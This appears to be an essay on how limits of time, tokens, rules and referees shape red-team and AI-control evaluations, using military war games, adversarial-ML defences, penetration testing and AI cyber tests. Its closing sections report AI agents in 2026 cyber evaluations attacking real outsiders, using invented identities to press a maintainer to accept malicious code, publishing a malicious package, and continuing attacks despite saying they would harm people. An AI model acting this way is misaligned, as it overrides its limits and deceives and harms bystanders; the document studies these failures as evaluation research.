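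In one test of how token budgets affect performance, UK AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens to attack its earlier simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to defeat, and tracked how many steps they completed as they used more tokens. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 22 steps by the end, and their progress had not levelled off, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. UK AISI expected both to do better with larger budgets.

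In another 2026 study, UK AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no plateau. Using the extra tokens required no extra skill from the person running the agent. In a joint study, UK AISI and the security company Irregular also found higher success rates with larger budgets on cyber tasks, and concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models.

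A cap can also distort comparisons over time. *More compute, more capability* found that raising the caps changes both how hard a task agents can solve and how fast AI appears to be progressing. This makes sense if newer models use extra tokens better, since a low cap would then hide more of their ability than of older models'. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, that estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but the median successful run on Zero Energy used 29 times as many.

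The number of attempts is part of the budget as well. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At GPT-5.5's success rate of two in ten, the chance of at least one success is 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both kinds of figure: the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one set at least once, and averaged a 59% success rate on another. Comparing those two results directly is not very informative. The right number of attempts, k, depends on whether a real attacker could try again after a failure. In UK AISI's earlier simulations, agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so they could try as often as their tokens allowed. In a real deployment, engineers might shut an assistant down after its first bad change.

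It is better to set the cap by what the assumed adversary could spend than by what the evaluator has left. A limit of $168 would hardly constrain an outside criminal, but an insurance company pays for its own assistant's tokens and can limit them. If the company enforces a limit of 5 million tokens on each coding task, giving the red team 100 million for one task would be unrealistic, unless the assistant could leave notes and continue the same attack across twenty tasks. The red team should be free to try continuing an attack this way.

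Whatever cap the evaluators choose, they could report the attack success rate at a quarter, a half and all of the budget. A curve that has flattened near zero is better evidence for the safeguards than one still climbing when the tokens run out. Carlini and colleagues similarly advise checking that a longer search makes no difference. A flat curve isn't conclusive, since an agent can get stuck on one bad approach however long it runs, but it rules out the simplest explanation for a null result, which is that the agent ran out of budget.

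### Days for outside evaluators

Calendar time limits people more than it limits agents. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, testers who stopped after a week would have reported a null result on those capabilities, and readers of their report might not have known that anything was missing.

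An evaluation needs more than a few days, even though agents now work very fast. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in less than a day, but people still need weeks to build the network, connect the model to its tools and read the records of what it did. In UK AISI's case, someone also had to notice that the router was wrong. If the deadline is short, evaluators will probably cut this work first and end up with many runs but little idea whether the runs measured what they wanted.

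A deadline also affects what kind of attack the red team tries. A team with five days will probably use methods it already has. The European rule of 12 weeks gives a team time to try a different plan if its first one fails.

### What short, restricted tests of US weapons still found

US military experience shows how informative a restricted red team's success can be. The Government Accountability Office's October 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reviewed cyber tests that the Department of Defense ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. The testers had limited time with each system, and their attacks did not cover the full range of threats to the weapons. Some weapons had not been tested at all.

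The testers nevertheless found serious weaknesses in nearly every system they examined. In one case, two people gained initial access in an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. The auditors concluded that the weaknesses the department knew about were probably a fraction of the total.

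Officials in charge of some of the weapons believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. That objection would be a good one for the insurance company's test with the release account, but anyone who raises it has to identify an advantage that decided the outcome. It is hard to see how nine seconds of guessing could depend on an unfair advantage, and an enemy would have far more time than the testers.

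The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, described similar limits in its annual reports from the early and middle 2010s. It wrote that the people running large training exercises seldom let red teams attack as fully as an advanced enemy would in a war. An attack that shut down the networks on the first morning would have spoiled training for thousands of troops, but the restrictions meant that the exercises produced little evidence about how well units could fight through a severe cyber attack. Even with these restrictions, the office judged in its report for 2014 that a determined attacker could probably gain a foothold in most of the department's networks.

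These limits mattered less than one might expect because the red teams usually won, and teams with more freedom would presumably have won too. If the teams had usually lost, the same limits would have made the results nearly worthless. The department later addressed the shortage of time with a standing red team, the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, which could work on a command's networks for months instead of starting over at each exercise.

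### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Machine-learning security has a longer record of null results that did not last. Typically, the inventors of a defence test it against existing attacks and report that it holds. Other researchers then take the time to design an attack for that particular defence, and break it.

When Athalye and colleagues did this in 2018, six of the seven defences they targeted classified 9% or fewer of the attacked pictures correctly, though the original papers had reported much better results. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry examined thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and got past all of them. This was more troubling because their inventors had known about the problem and had tried to test against attackers who adapted. The language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025 did no better.

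| Study | Before attackers adapted | After |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Inventors reported useful protection | Seven defences: six defeated, one partly defeated |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Inventors reported useful protection, with some adaptation | All thirteen defences defeated |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Most attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time | Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time |

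These numbers overstate how often defences fail in general, because researchers choose which defences to attack and may prefer ones that look breakable. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues also examined adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures, and found that its inventors' claims held up. This exception is valuable because it shows that adaptive attacks can be used to distinguish stronger defences from weaker ones, which would be impossible if every defence failed.

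Even after allowing for selection, the record is a strong reason to distrust a null result from a red team that had no chance to adapt. Adapting takes time after the defence is finished, and evaluation schedules often leave none. If the insurance company's engineers keep adjusting the monitor until the day before the test, the red team will be using methods designed for an older version against a defence it has never seen. The company would do better to freeze the monitor first, then give the red team several weeks and enough tokens to try another approach when one fails.

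## Referees who restricted the opposing force in military exercises

A red team can have plenty of time, tools and information and still prove very little if the referee changes the rules once the team starts winning. Critics say this happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The command's work included developing ways for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to fight together.

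*How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* (Jones, 2024) reports that the game took two years to prepare and involved more than 13,500 people. Congress had told the command to use both live forces and simulation, so troops exercised at nine sites while 17 other sites ran simulations. The simulations combined 42 computer models that the services had each built for their own purposes.

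General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed its experiments, described the aims at a Pentagon briefing that September. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), lists four main concepts under test:

- Operational net assessment: pooling intelligence about an enemy's forces, politics and economy in order to predict how it would react.
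- Effects-based operations: choosing military, diplomatic and economic actions by their expected effect on the enemy.
- A standing headquarters: 55 specialists who could quickly form the core of a new commander's staff.
- An interagency group: officials who connect the military commander with other government departments.

Together, these were supposed to let US forces win a war in weeks instead of months, an idea the command called rapid decisive operations.

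An earlier event, Unified Vision 2001, had tested whether the idea made sense at all. Cash said it produced the real surprises, such as how much commanders gained from talking constantly over a shared network, and that special forces used its lessons in Afghanistan. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who belonged to a Pentagon red team that supported Millennium Challenge, are more critical of the preparations. In *Six Rules for Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2015), they write that independent analysts of the smaller tests found such serious problems that they recommended scrapping the concepts, and that the command replaced the analysts.

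The scenario was set in 2007. The US side, called Blue, had a staff of 350. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led an opposing force of 90, called Red, and played a rogue general in a country resembling Iran or Iraq. According to Jones, Kernan said publicly that "this is free play" and that Van Riper had the opportunity to win.

### The strike on the fleet

Blue gave the rogue general an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. By then Van Riper had tried twice to open talks and watched Blue move large forces into the Gulf. On 26 July he rehearsed an attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. He concluded that he had to strike first.

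Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier and signalled to pilots with lights on airfield towers, so Blue had few messages to intercept. Missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft then overwhelmed the fleet's defences. In Jones's account, 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes.

In his memo of 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper wrote that Red's small boats, fishing fleet and captured freighters had minimal effects, although many retellings give the credit to swarms of small boats.

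The number of ships lost depends on who was counting and why. The memo includes an assessment by a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare, who had commanded a group that trained sailors to control damage and fight fires. The officer used the simulated hits to judge which ships the missiles had destroyed and which they had put out of action. A ship that is out of action may still be afloat, so the usual figure of 19 ships "sunk" may overstate how many sank. The ships the officer counted as lost included major warships and four amphibious ships, which carry landing troops.

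The referees ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. They returned many of the others to play as fully operational and a few as damaged and slowed. Van Riper called this a "re-engineered" number, based on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on. If he is right, the referees' figure reflects how much damage Blue could take without disrupting the schedule, so there is no reason to assume that the true damage lies between that figure and the expert's.

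### Faults in the simulation

The expert judged what the simulated hits would have done to the ships, but Red might not have scored those hits in a real war. Kernan described two faults that favoured Red. Ships taking part in the live landing had to stay in set lanes near the shore, and the computers moved the simulated ships to match. This suddenly put a fleet that would normally have stayed over the horizon within sight of land, at about the time Red attacked. The simulated ships' self-defence systems also began attacking civilian traffic, so the operators had to switch those systems off.

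Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical article on a warship blog, argues that Van Riper had no basis for claiming victory in those conditions. It adds that the command's 752-page final report does not mention these faults as the cause of the loss. The blogger could not reconcile the different accounts. The article also repeats a naval analyst's allegation that Van Riper invented the forces that sank the fleet. This allegation fits poorly with the memo, which describes a high standard of proof for every capability Red asked for.

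Another fault described in the memo was that Blue's simulated missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, Blue's losses fell by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. This is good evidence that the fault made little difference, but it does not show how much the ships' position or disabled defences mattered, and these also affected their chances against missiles fired from the surface. The simulation probably exaggerated the disaster, and nobody seems to have established by how much. Seven weeks after the strike, a reporter asked Kernan whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, and he said he had not had an opportunity to assess it.

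Blue's staff were also short of practice. The headquarters that had spent 18 months preparing for the game went to Afghanistan in June, and its replacement had less than two weeks' notice.

Even if all of these objections are right, Blue's staff still missed the signs that Red was about to attack. Cash could see both sides' plans and knew the attack was coming. The operational net assessment should have warned the staff, but they had no idea, although their commander suspected something. The position of the ships cannot explain this failure. Control evaluators can also judge each step of an attack separately. If the insurance company's red team got a harmful change past the monitor and then released it through a server that the referee had misconfigured, the release would be doubtful evidence, but the monitor would still have missed the change.

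Other faults in the exercise helped Blue. Its ships fired 117 missiles at Red's ballistic missiles, although 68 were of a type that could not intercept them. The Navy expected to have only 50 of the suitable type by 2008, a year after the scenario was set. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw conclusions from the defence's apparent success.

### Restrictions on Red

Van Riper's memo remained secret for more than two decades. Jones requested it in 2013 while working at the National Security Archive, a group that seeks the release of government records. The Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it (National Security Archive, 2024).

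For each restriction, Van Riper rated how much it would affect anyone's ability to assess the concepts. The table gives the main ones.

| Restriction on Red | Reason the referees gave | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. except in response to Blue | Too few Blue staff to work round the clock | Significant |
| Two revisions of the night rules, on 28 and 29 July | None recorded | Minimal |
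| No attacks on Blue's forces as they deployed before the start | Blue could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
| No hiding whether the rogue general was acting for the government, at the start | Too few officials to handle the problem | Significant |
| No shooting down of a US transport aircraft | The computer handling the deployment had too little memory | Moderate to significant |
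| No chemical weapons | Out of character, and later a matter of secrecy | Significant |
| Orders that bypassed the Red commander from 29 July | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings | Very significant |
| Surrender of Red's troops on two islands | To simplify Blue's planning | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

Van Riper called these ratings subjective, and he had an obvious interest in the matter. He also acknowledged that he could not see how well Blue's new procedures worked inside Blue's headquarters. In his favour, he rated some grievances as minor, including the simulated news channel, which he considered heavily biased towards Blue, and Blue's unexpected acquisition of allies. He thought the changes to the night rules had mainly distracted his staff for two days, but he wrote that nobody should use the results of the night fighting to evaluate the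 concepts.

Under the original night rules, neither side was expected to do much. The version of 29 July let both sides move their ground forces but allowed only Blue to start a fight. A general who knows the enemy cannot attack before 9 a.m. can rest troops, move supplies and leave positions lightly guarded. A control evaluation would have the same problem if the red team could submit harmful changes only during office hours, when the engineers who review them are at their desks.

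### Chemical weapons and the missing enemy

On 29 July Van Riper said that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow this because it did not fit the character of the rogue general. Cash gave the same reason in September. Van Riper replied that he was playing the character that the command's own specialists had written, who was clearly willing to use chemical weapons if Blue landed on the mainland.

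On 1 August, the officer then acting as Red's commander asked again. The referees refused because Blue would have needed to respond with methods too secret for the game. Two days later, they gave Blue's senior mentor control over the location of Red's chemical weapons. Kernan, giving reporters a more practical reason, said the transport aircraft for the live landing were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed somewhere else, but it didn't have the time or training areas to do so during the game.

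Kernan's reason is the most convincing of these because it explains why a realistic attack would have spoiled the event. But it also most clearly leaves open whether the assumed adversary could have made that attack. If the attack was out of character, the referees were correcting a mistake in how Red played its part, but if the problem was the aircraft schedule, the exercise did not test the concepts against an attack the adversary could have made. Both sides could have settled this by agreeing on a written description of the adversary before anyone knew who would benefit.

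The most damaging restriction also began on 29 July, when the exercise director started bypassing Van Riper and sending instructions to the officer playing Red's chief of staff. Van Riper wrote that from then on, Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who "could win".

The memo quotes messages showing how Red was run in his place. Under one, Red's units had to turn on their air-defence radars and absorb the strikes that Blue was expected to make. If that did not clear a safe route for Blue's aircraft, the referees would switch off the remaining defences in the simulation. Another message was about providing a corridor for the landing force through the coastal missile defences. Jones reports that Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

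The referees then scripted more of the exercise. On 5 August Blue found that it could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands, so the referees had Red's troops surrender on two of them. Blue was also hunting the rogue general but could not find him in the simulation with its own sensors. The referees gave Blue a location for him each day from 5 August until his scripted death on 9 August.

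Van Riper offered three possible explanations for Blue's difficulty on the islands: the designers had made Red too strong, the operational net assessment had failed to direct Blue's attacks well, or the simulation had left Red with troops it should have lost. Only the second would be evidence against the concepts. The referees had Red's troops surrender and so lost the chance to find out which explanation was correct.

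The analysts also assumed that when Blue destroyed parts of Red's communications network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper's staff had to brief them in detail before they accepted that Red would use other means. The assumption looks less plausible since the 2026 war, in which Iran's Revolutionary Guard gave its 31 provincial commands authority in advance to launch attacks. Just Security compares this to Van Riper's decentralised force. It is evidence that Red's methods of command were realistic, but not that the strike on the fleet was.

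### The case for the referees

Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming and interviewed most of the senior officials involved, argued in War on the Rocks in 2015 that the popular story is misleading because it comes mostly from Van Riper. Zenko thought the game's shortcomings were inevitable given Congress's requirements, confusion about objectives, and unclear, shifting lines of authority. He later told Jones that the live exercises could not have continued realistically without the fleet. Still, he did not dismiss Van Riper, and he called the memo "devastating" in its specific criticisms.

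The live troops seriously constrained the exercise. A simulation can pause overnight and restart from an earlier point, but an aircraft needed for the war in Afghanistan could not wait for Blue to win the simulated battle. Soldiers who had travelled to a training site would have learned little by sitting in a camp because their transport had sunk in the simulation. Kernan said that organisers try to salvage the training in any event involving troops, because training time is precious.

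A blog post, *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), quotes General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, arguing for refloating the fleet. Pace said that if Red killed Blue on the first day, the organisers could either leave Blue idle for 13 days or revive it and get 13 more days of experiment. USJFCOM's deputy commander, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, said that an event of this size always needed some scripting.

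Kernan's broader defence was that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. An exercise trains existing forces in existing methods. Millennium Challenge was an experiment that tested ideas about future wars, so the organisers had to create the situations in which they could observe those ideas. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002), a Pentagon news story, called the event an experiment six days before it started, so Kernan had not invented the distinction to excuse the result.

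The distinction between an exercise and an experiment is real, but it hurts the command's case more than it helps. Scripting does little harm to training, because troops can practise a landing whether or not they earned the right to make it. An experiment, however, must allow its hypothesis to fail. Cash told reporters that he wanted concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail. Kernan accused Van Riper of thinking in terms of exercises, but on this point Van Riper better understood what an experiment requires. He ended his memo by writing that the command could credibly present the game only as a training exercise.

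Cash also distinguished an opposing force, which plays the enemy in a fight, from a red team, which attacks the idea under test from the moment somebody writes it down. He complained that Van Riper treated them as the same. A control red team usually has to do both jobs, playing a hostile model in order to find flaws in the safeguards. If the organisers want only a convincing opponent for training, they should say so before the red team starts looking for ways to win.

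Van Riper may also have exploited the game's artificial limits. Kernan said that Van Riper "knew exactly when" Blue had to do certain things. A real enemy would not know that a landing had to happen within a particular 36 hours because the aircraft were due elsewhere. But Kernan also said that Van Riper had declined extra information and did not know some of the constraints. Both statements could be true if Van Riper worked out the schedule from what he could see, but that would mean the organisers had let the enemy see enough to infer it.

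### Restarting play, limiting it and claiming success

The command restarted play after the fleet's loss, limited what Red could do afterwards, and claimed that the game supported its concepts. Critics often treat these three actions as one, but each deserves a separate judgment.

Restarting play was reasonable. It resembles the leg-ups in tests of European banks, except that the defenders got the help. As with a leg-up, the later stages show how Blue would do if it survived the opening strike, not its overall chance of winning. The organisers should therefore keep the first result and report it beside the later ones.

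The command did this poorly. According to Jones, its final report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Anderson and Dilegge write that the referees restored the fleet several times, took capabilities away from Red each time, and promised that the analysis would include the earlier runs, which it did not. The memo describes only one large revision of the ship losses, but it reports that the referees' rulings differed from the simulation's results throughout the game, on land, in the air and at sea.

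The limits on Red's later play are harder to judge, because some had a clear purpose and others went well beyond it. The referees had to keep a route open for the live landing, or the troops would have missed it. But the 36-hour window does not obviously explain why the referees were still scripting surrenders and supplying the general's location a week later. They could have scripted the landing for the troops, labelled those hours as training, and let Red and Blue fight on in a separate run of the simulation. Kernan said he would prefer to do much of this testing in simulation, where the organisers can stop, go back and try again.

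Once the referees have fixed the outcome, Blue's victory provides no evidence about its concepts. Blue would win whether those concepts were weak or sound, so the likelihood ratio of a Blue victory is 1.

The command admitted in its final report that the organisers eventually constrained Red's free play to the point where the end state was scripted, and that this ensured Blue's victory and allowed the game to move on to the period after the fighting. Yet in the introduction to the same report, published online by the Hoover Institution, the command calls the game its "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". The game was extensive, but "realistic" is difficult to defend for the part in which Red could not win.

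Some of the command's statements overclaimed more than others. According to Anderson and Dilegge, the deputy commander announced that the game had validated the concepts, which led Van Riper to criticise it in public. Kernan was more careful at the September briefing, where he put forward only the standing headquarters and the interagency group, and said that effects-based operations and operational net assessment needed more work. Those last two concepts depended most on predicting how an enemy would behave.

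A scripted game can provide some evidence for a standing headquarters. The organisers wanted to see whether Blue's staff could plan a raid at very short notice, so they forced the raid to happen. Kernan said that whether Blue won mattered less than whether the commander could get the intelligence, make a decision and pass it on in time. A fixed event is a good test of that. Van Riper wrote that it was difficult to see how any scripted event could help assess the concepts, but that seems too strong for a concept that is mostly about how fast a staff can organise itself.

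The insurance company could use scripting in the same limited way. It could send a harmful change straight to its engineers and measure how quickly they raise the alarm and shut the assistant down. The result would be useful even though the red team had no choice, but it would not show whether the engineers could handle an unscripted attack.

Scripting can also create false successes. During a review on 1 August, Blue's commander praised a proposed special forces raid as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to the memo, the information for the raid had come directly from the referees' own special forces cell, and they later "reverse-engineered" it to fit the database. At the September briefing, Cash said operational net assessment had persuaded the commander to choose special forces over a large conventional attack, a choice the commander had stressed in the review. This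 was probably the same operation. If so, the success that reporters heard about relied on information that the tool had not supplied.

Even a fair game would not have validated the concepts by itself. Anderson and Dilegge argue that a single war game can reveal problems but never validate an idea, and that a series of games can discredit a bad one. They note that the US Naval War College tested its plans for war with Japan in a great many games. If Blue had fought the opening battle again with its ships over the horizon and their defences working, the command would have learned how much of the disaster was real and how much came from the way the exercise was set up.

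### The Japanese games before Midway

The best-known warning about biased referees comes from the Japanese navy, which in the spring of 1942 rehearsed its plan to capture Midway, a US-held atoll in the Pacific. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), Japan lost several carriers in the game, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation. In the real battle that June, the US Navy sank all four carriers in the Japanese striking force.

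According to the fuller account that Japanese officers published after the war, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers in the war game, and an umpire threw dice to settle the result. The dice gave nine hits, which sank two carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three, so that only one carrier was sunk. That carrier reappeared in a later part of the games, which dealt with operations farther south.

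Ugaki may have had a point about the bombers, though his ruling looks terrible in hindsight. In the real battle, land-based aircraft from Midway did not hit any Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Three hits was therefore closer than nine to what the land-based aircraft achieved, although Ugaki could not have known that. Bringing the sunk carrier back for a different operation was also an ordinary restart, much like refloating the American fleet in 2002.

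The planners' more serious failure was that they didn't pursue the problem after the ruling. The dice had raised the possibility that an enemy might catch the carriers at a bad moment, and this remained a danger whether or not land-based bombers were the most likely attackers. The planners could have accepted Ugaki's three hits and still asked what would happen if American carriers were nearby. A referee in a control evaluation faces the same choice when a red team wins by an implausible route. The referee may be right to rule out the attack, but somebody should then check whether a more plausible attack could exploit the same weakness.

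The Americans had broken enough of the Japanese navy's code to know that the attack was coming, so the umpires' rulings do not fully explain the defeat. A more honest game would not have revealed to the Japanese that the Americans knew. At most, it might have led them to search more carefully for American carriers before committing their own aircraft.

### Cope India 2004

Referees can also hold back the stronger side. In February 2004, American F-15 fighters flew mock battles against the Indian Air Force at Gwalior in central India, in the first of the Cope India exercises. The Americans did badly, losing more than 90% of the time according to a member of Congress, and press reports treated the result as a shock.

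The rules explain at least part of this result. At India's request, the Americans fought outnumbered roughly three to one and could not make normal use of their long-range radar-guided missiles. Accounts differ on whether the rules excluded those missiles or only shortened their simulated range. Either way, the F-15 pilots lost much of their ability to shoot before the Indian pilots could see them, which is how they would have preferred to fight a larger force.

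A loss under those rules is weak evidence that the Americans would lose a real air battle, because even good pilots with good aircraft might lose when outnumbered and without their best weapon. The US Air Force was also seeking money for the new F-22 fighter, so it had a reason not to play down the defeat. As with Millennium Challenge, people with an interest in the result could quote the score and leave out the conditions.

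The exercise was still useful for the narrower purpose of practising close fighting against superior numbers, which pilots might face if their long-range missiles failed or ran out. The Americans had expected less varied tactics from their opponents, and some reportedly came away reconsidering their assumptions about air combat. To learn how much the missiles mattered, the two air forces could have repeated the battles with the missiles restored and the numerical odds unchanged.

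## Limits that protect people outside the test

Some limits on a red team protect people who never agreed to take part in the test. These limits can be right even if they make the test less realistic, because an evaluator has to spare bystanders, though a real attacker would not. Penetration testers have worked with this conflict for decades. They attack systems that other people depend on, and much of what they do would be a crime without permission.

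### What rules of engagement contain

Testers and their client settle the limits in a document called the rules of engagement. The NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues describes these rules as detailed guidelines and constraints, fixed before the test starts, that let the testers carry out the listed activities without asking for permission each time. Such rules normally cover:

- Authority: a signed statement from someone with the power to permit the test.
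- Targets: which systems, network addresses and buildings the testers may attack, and which they must leave alone.
- Methods: which techniques the client forbids, such as flooding a service until nobody can use it.
- Hours: when the testers may work, so that an accident does not shut down a busy system.
- Contacts: whom each side can call, at any hour, if something goes wrong.
- Stop conditions: the events that pause or end the test, such as damage to a live system or signs of a real intruder.

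The US General Services Administration, which provides property and technology services to the federal government, has a guide to penetration tests and expects signed rules of engagement before a test begins.

Each of these entries limits what the result can show. If the rules exclude the payroll server, a report that nobody reached it is no evidence of how well the company protects it. When a stop condition makes testers abandon an attack to protect a live database, the attack has not failed, so anyone counting successes should count it separately.

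An organisation can authorise attacks only on things it controls. The insurance company could let a red team attack its own code repository, but it could not give permission on behalf of the firm that hosts its servers or the volunteers who write the free software it uses.

### The arrests in Iowa

In September 2019, penetration testers Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa shortly after midnight, set off the alarm and waited for the police. The state court administration had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire, to test the security of court buildings and computers, and they showed the deputies a letter of authorisation from the state. The county sheriff then arrived and objected that the building belonged to the county, so the state had no right to let anyone break into it.

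The deputies arrested both men, who spent most of a day in jail on burglary charges. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Six years later, the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000 to settle a lawsuit.

The contract documents were also inconsistent about the permitted hours, and state officials said afterwards that they had not expected anyone to force their way into a building. The rules could be read to support either the testers or the client, and the county had never seen them. A phone call to the owner of each building would probably have prevented the incident.

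DeMercurio and Wynn did at least stop when an official challenged them. They had names, a letter and a strong reason to avoid prison. An AI agent has none of these, so its operators have to make more of the decisions that rules of engagement leave to a human tester's judgment.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cyber evaluation in which agents attacked people who had not given permission. According to UK AISI, the team wanted to compare an existing simulated network with a new one, so it had seven models attack the two networks in 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

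The team had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents open internet access, as it usually did in its cyber tests. In this test, the access was meant for downloading tools. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in their attacks or not to deceive people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models that had been through safety training.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided, and that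 this had depended on alert people, not on any technical barrier.

The behaviour began on 25 July, in an evaluation that had no monitor of its own. It was discovered on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

One cause was that the team had set up some tasks wrongly, so the agent believed no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. This does not explain every case, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Another cause was that UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

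Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They were not entirely independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused what it had left behind. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had. Open internet access endangered outsiders and also connected runs that the evaluators had meant to keep separate.

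### Why the model carried on

At first UK AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 knew it was dealing with real people. The model had called them "personas", as though the organisers had invented them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake.

In a long run, an agent's record of its own work eventually grows too long for it to handle, so software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

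Once the researchers had added about four of the 16 pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

Other models showed the same gap less severely. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often continued in conditions where they said, when asked, that someone would be harmed. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have suspected that its conduct was being tested. The gap depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

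Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers do. In about a third, it reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person it had chosen to attack must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task.

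An ordinary mistake does not easily explain this evidence, because a confused model should have stopped once it had the facts. But the evidence has two weaknesses. The reruns were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. The correction also appeared in a summary, whereas an operator would normally put such an order in the instructions. In addition, the researchers had little information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so their account of the cause is a hypothesis.

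To measure how common the behaviour was, they placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges, each starting after several failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Claude models did so in at most 1%. When Mythos 5 didn't try, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. A model that stops only because of practical obstacles may continue once it is capable enough to overcome them.

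### Four incidents in Anthropic's exercises

UK AISI had meant to provide internet access, but in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, its models had access because of mistakes in setting up the exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and none stated which systems were in scope. The same outside partner had built all four exercises, and the filters against cyber misuse were off, as is usual in such tests.

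| Model | What else went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Material inside the exercise led to real internet services | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company in four separate runs |
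| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically partway through | Broke into a third party's system, and stopped after recognising a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model disabled its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Tried repeatedly to give up, then broke into a third party's system |

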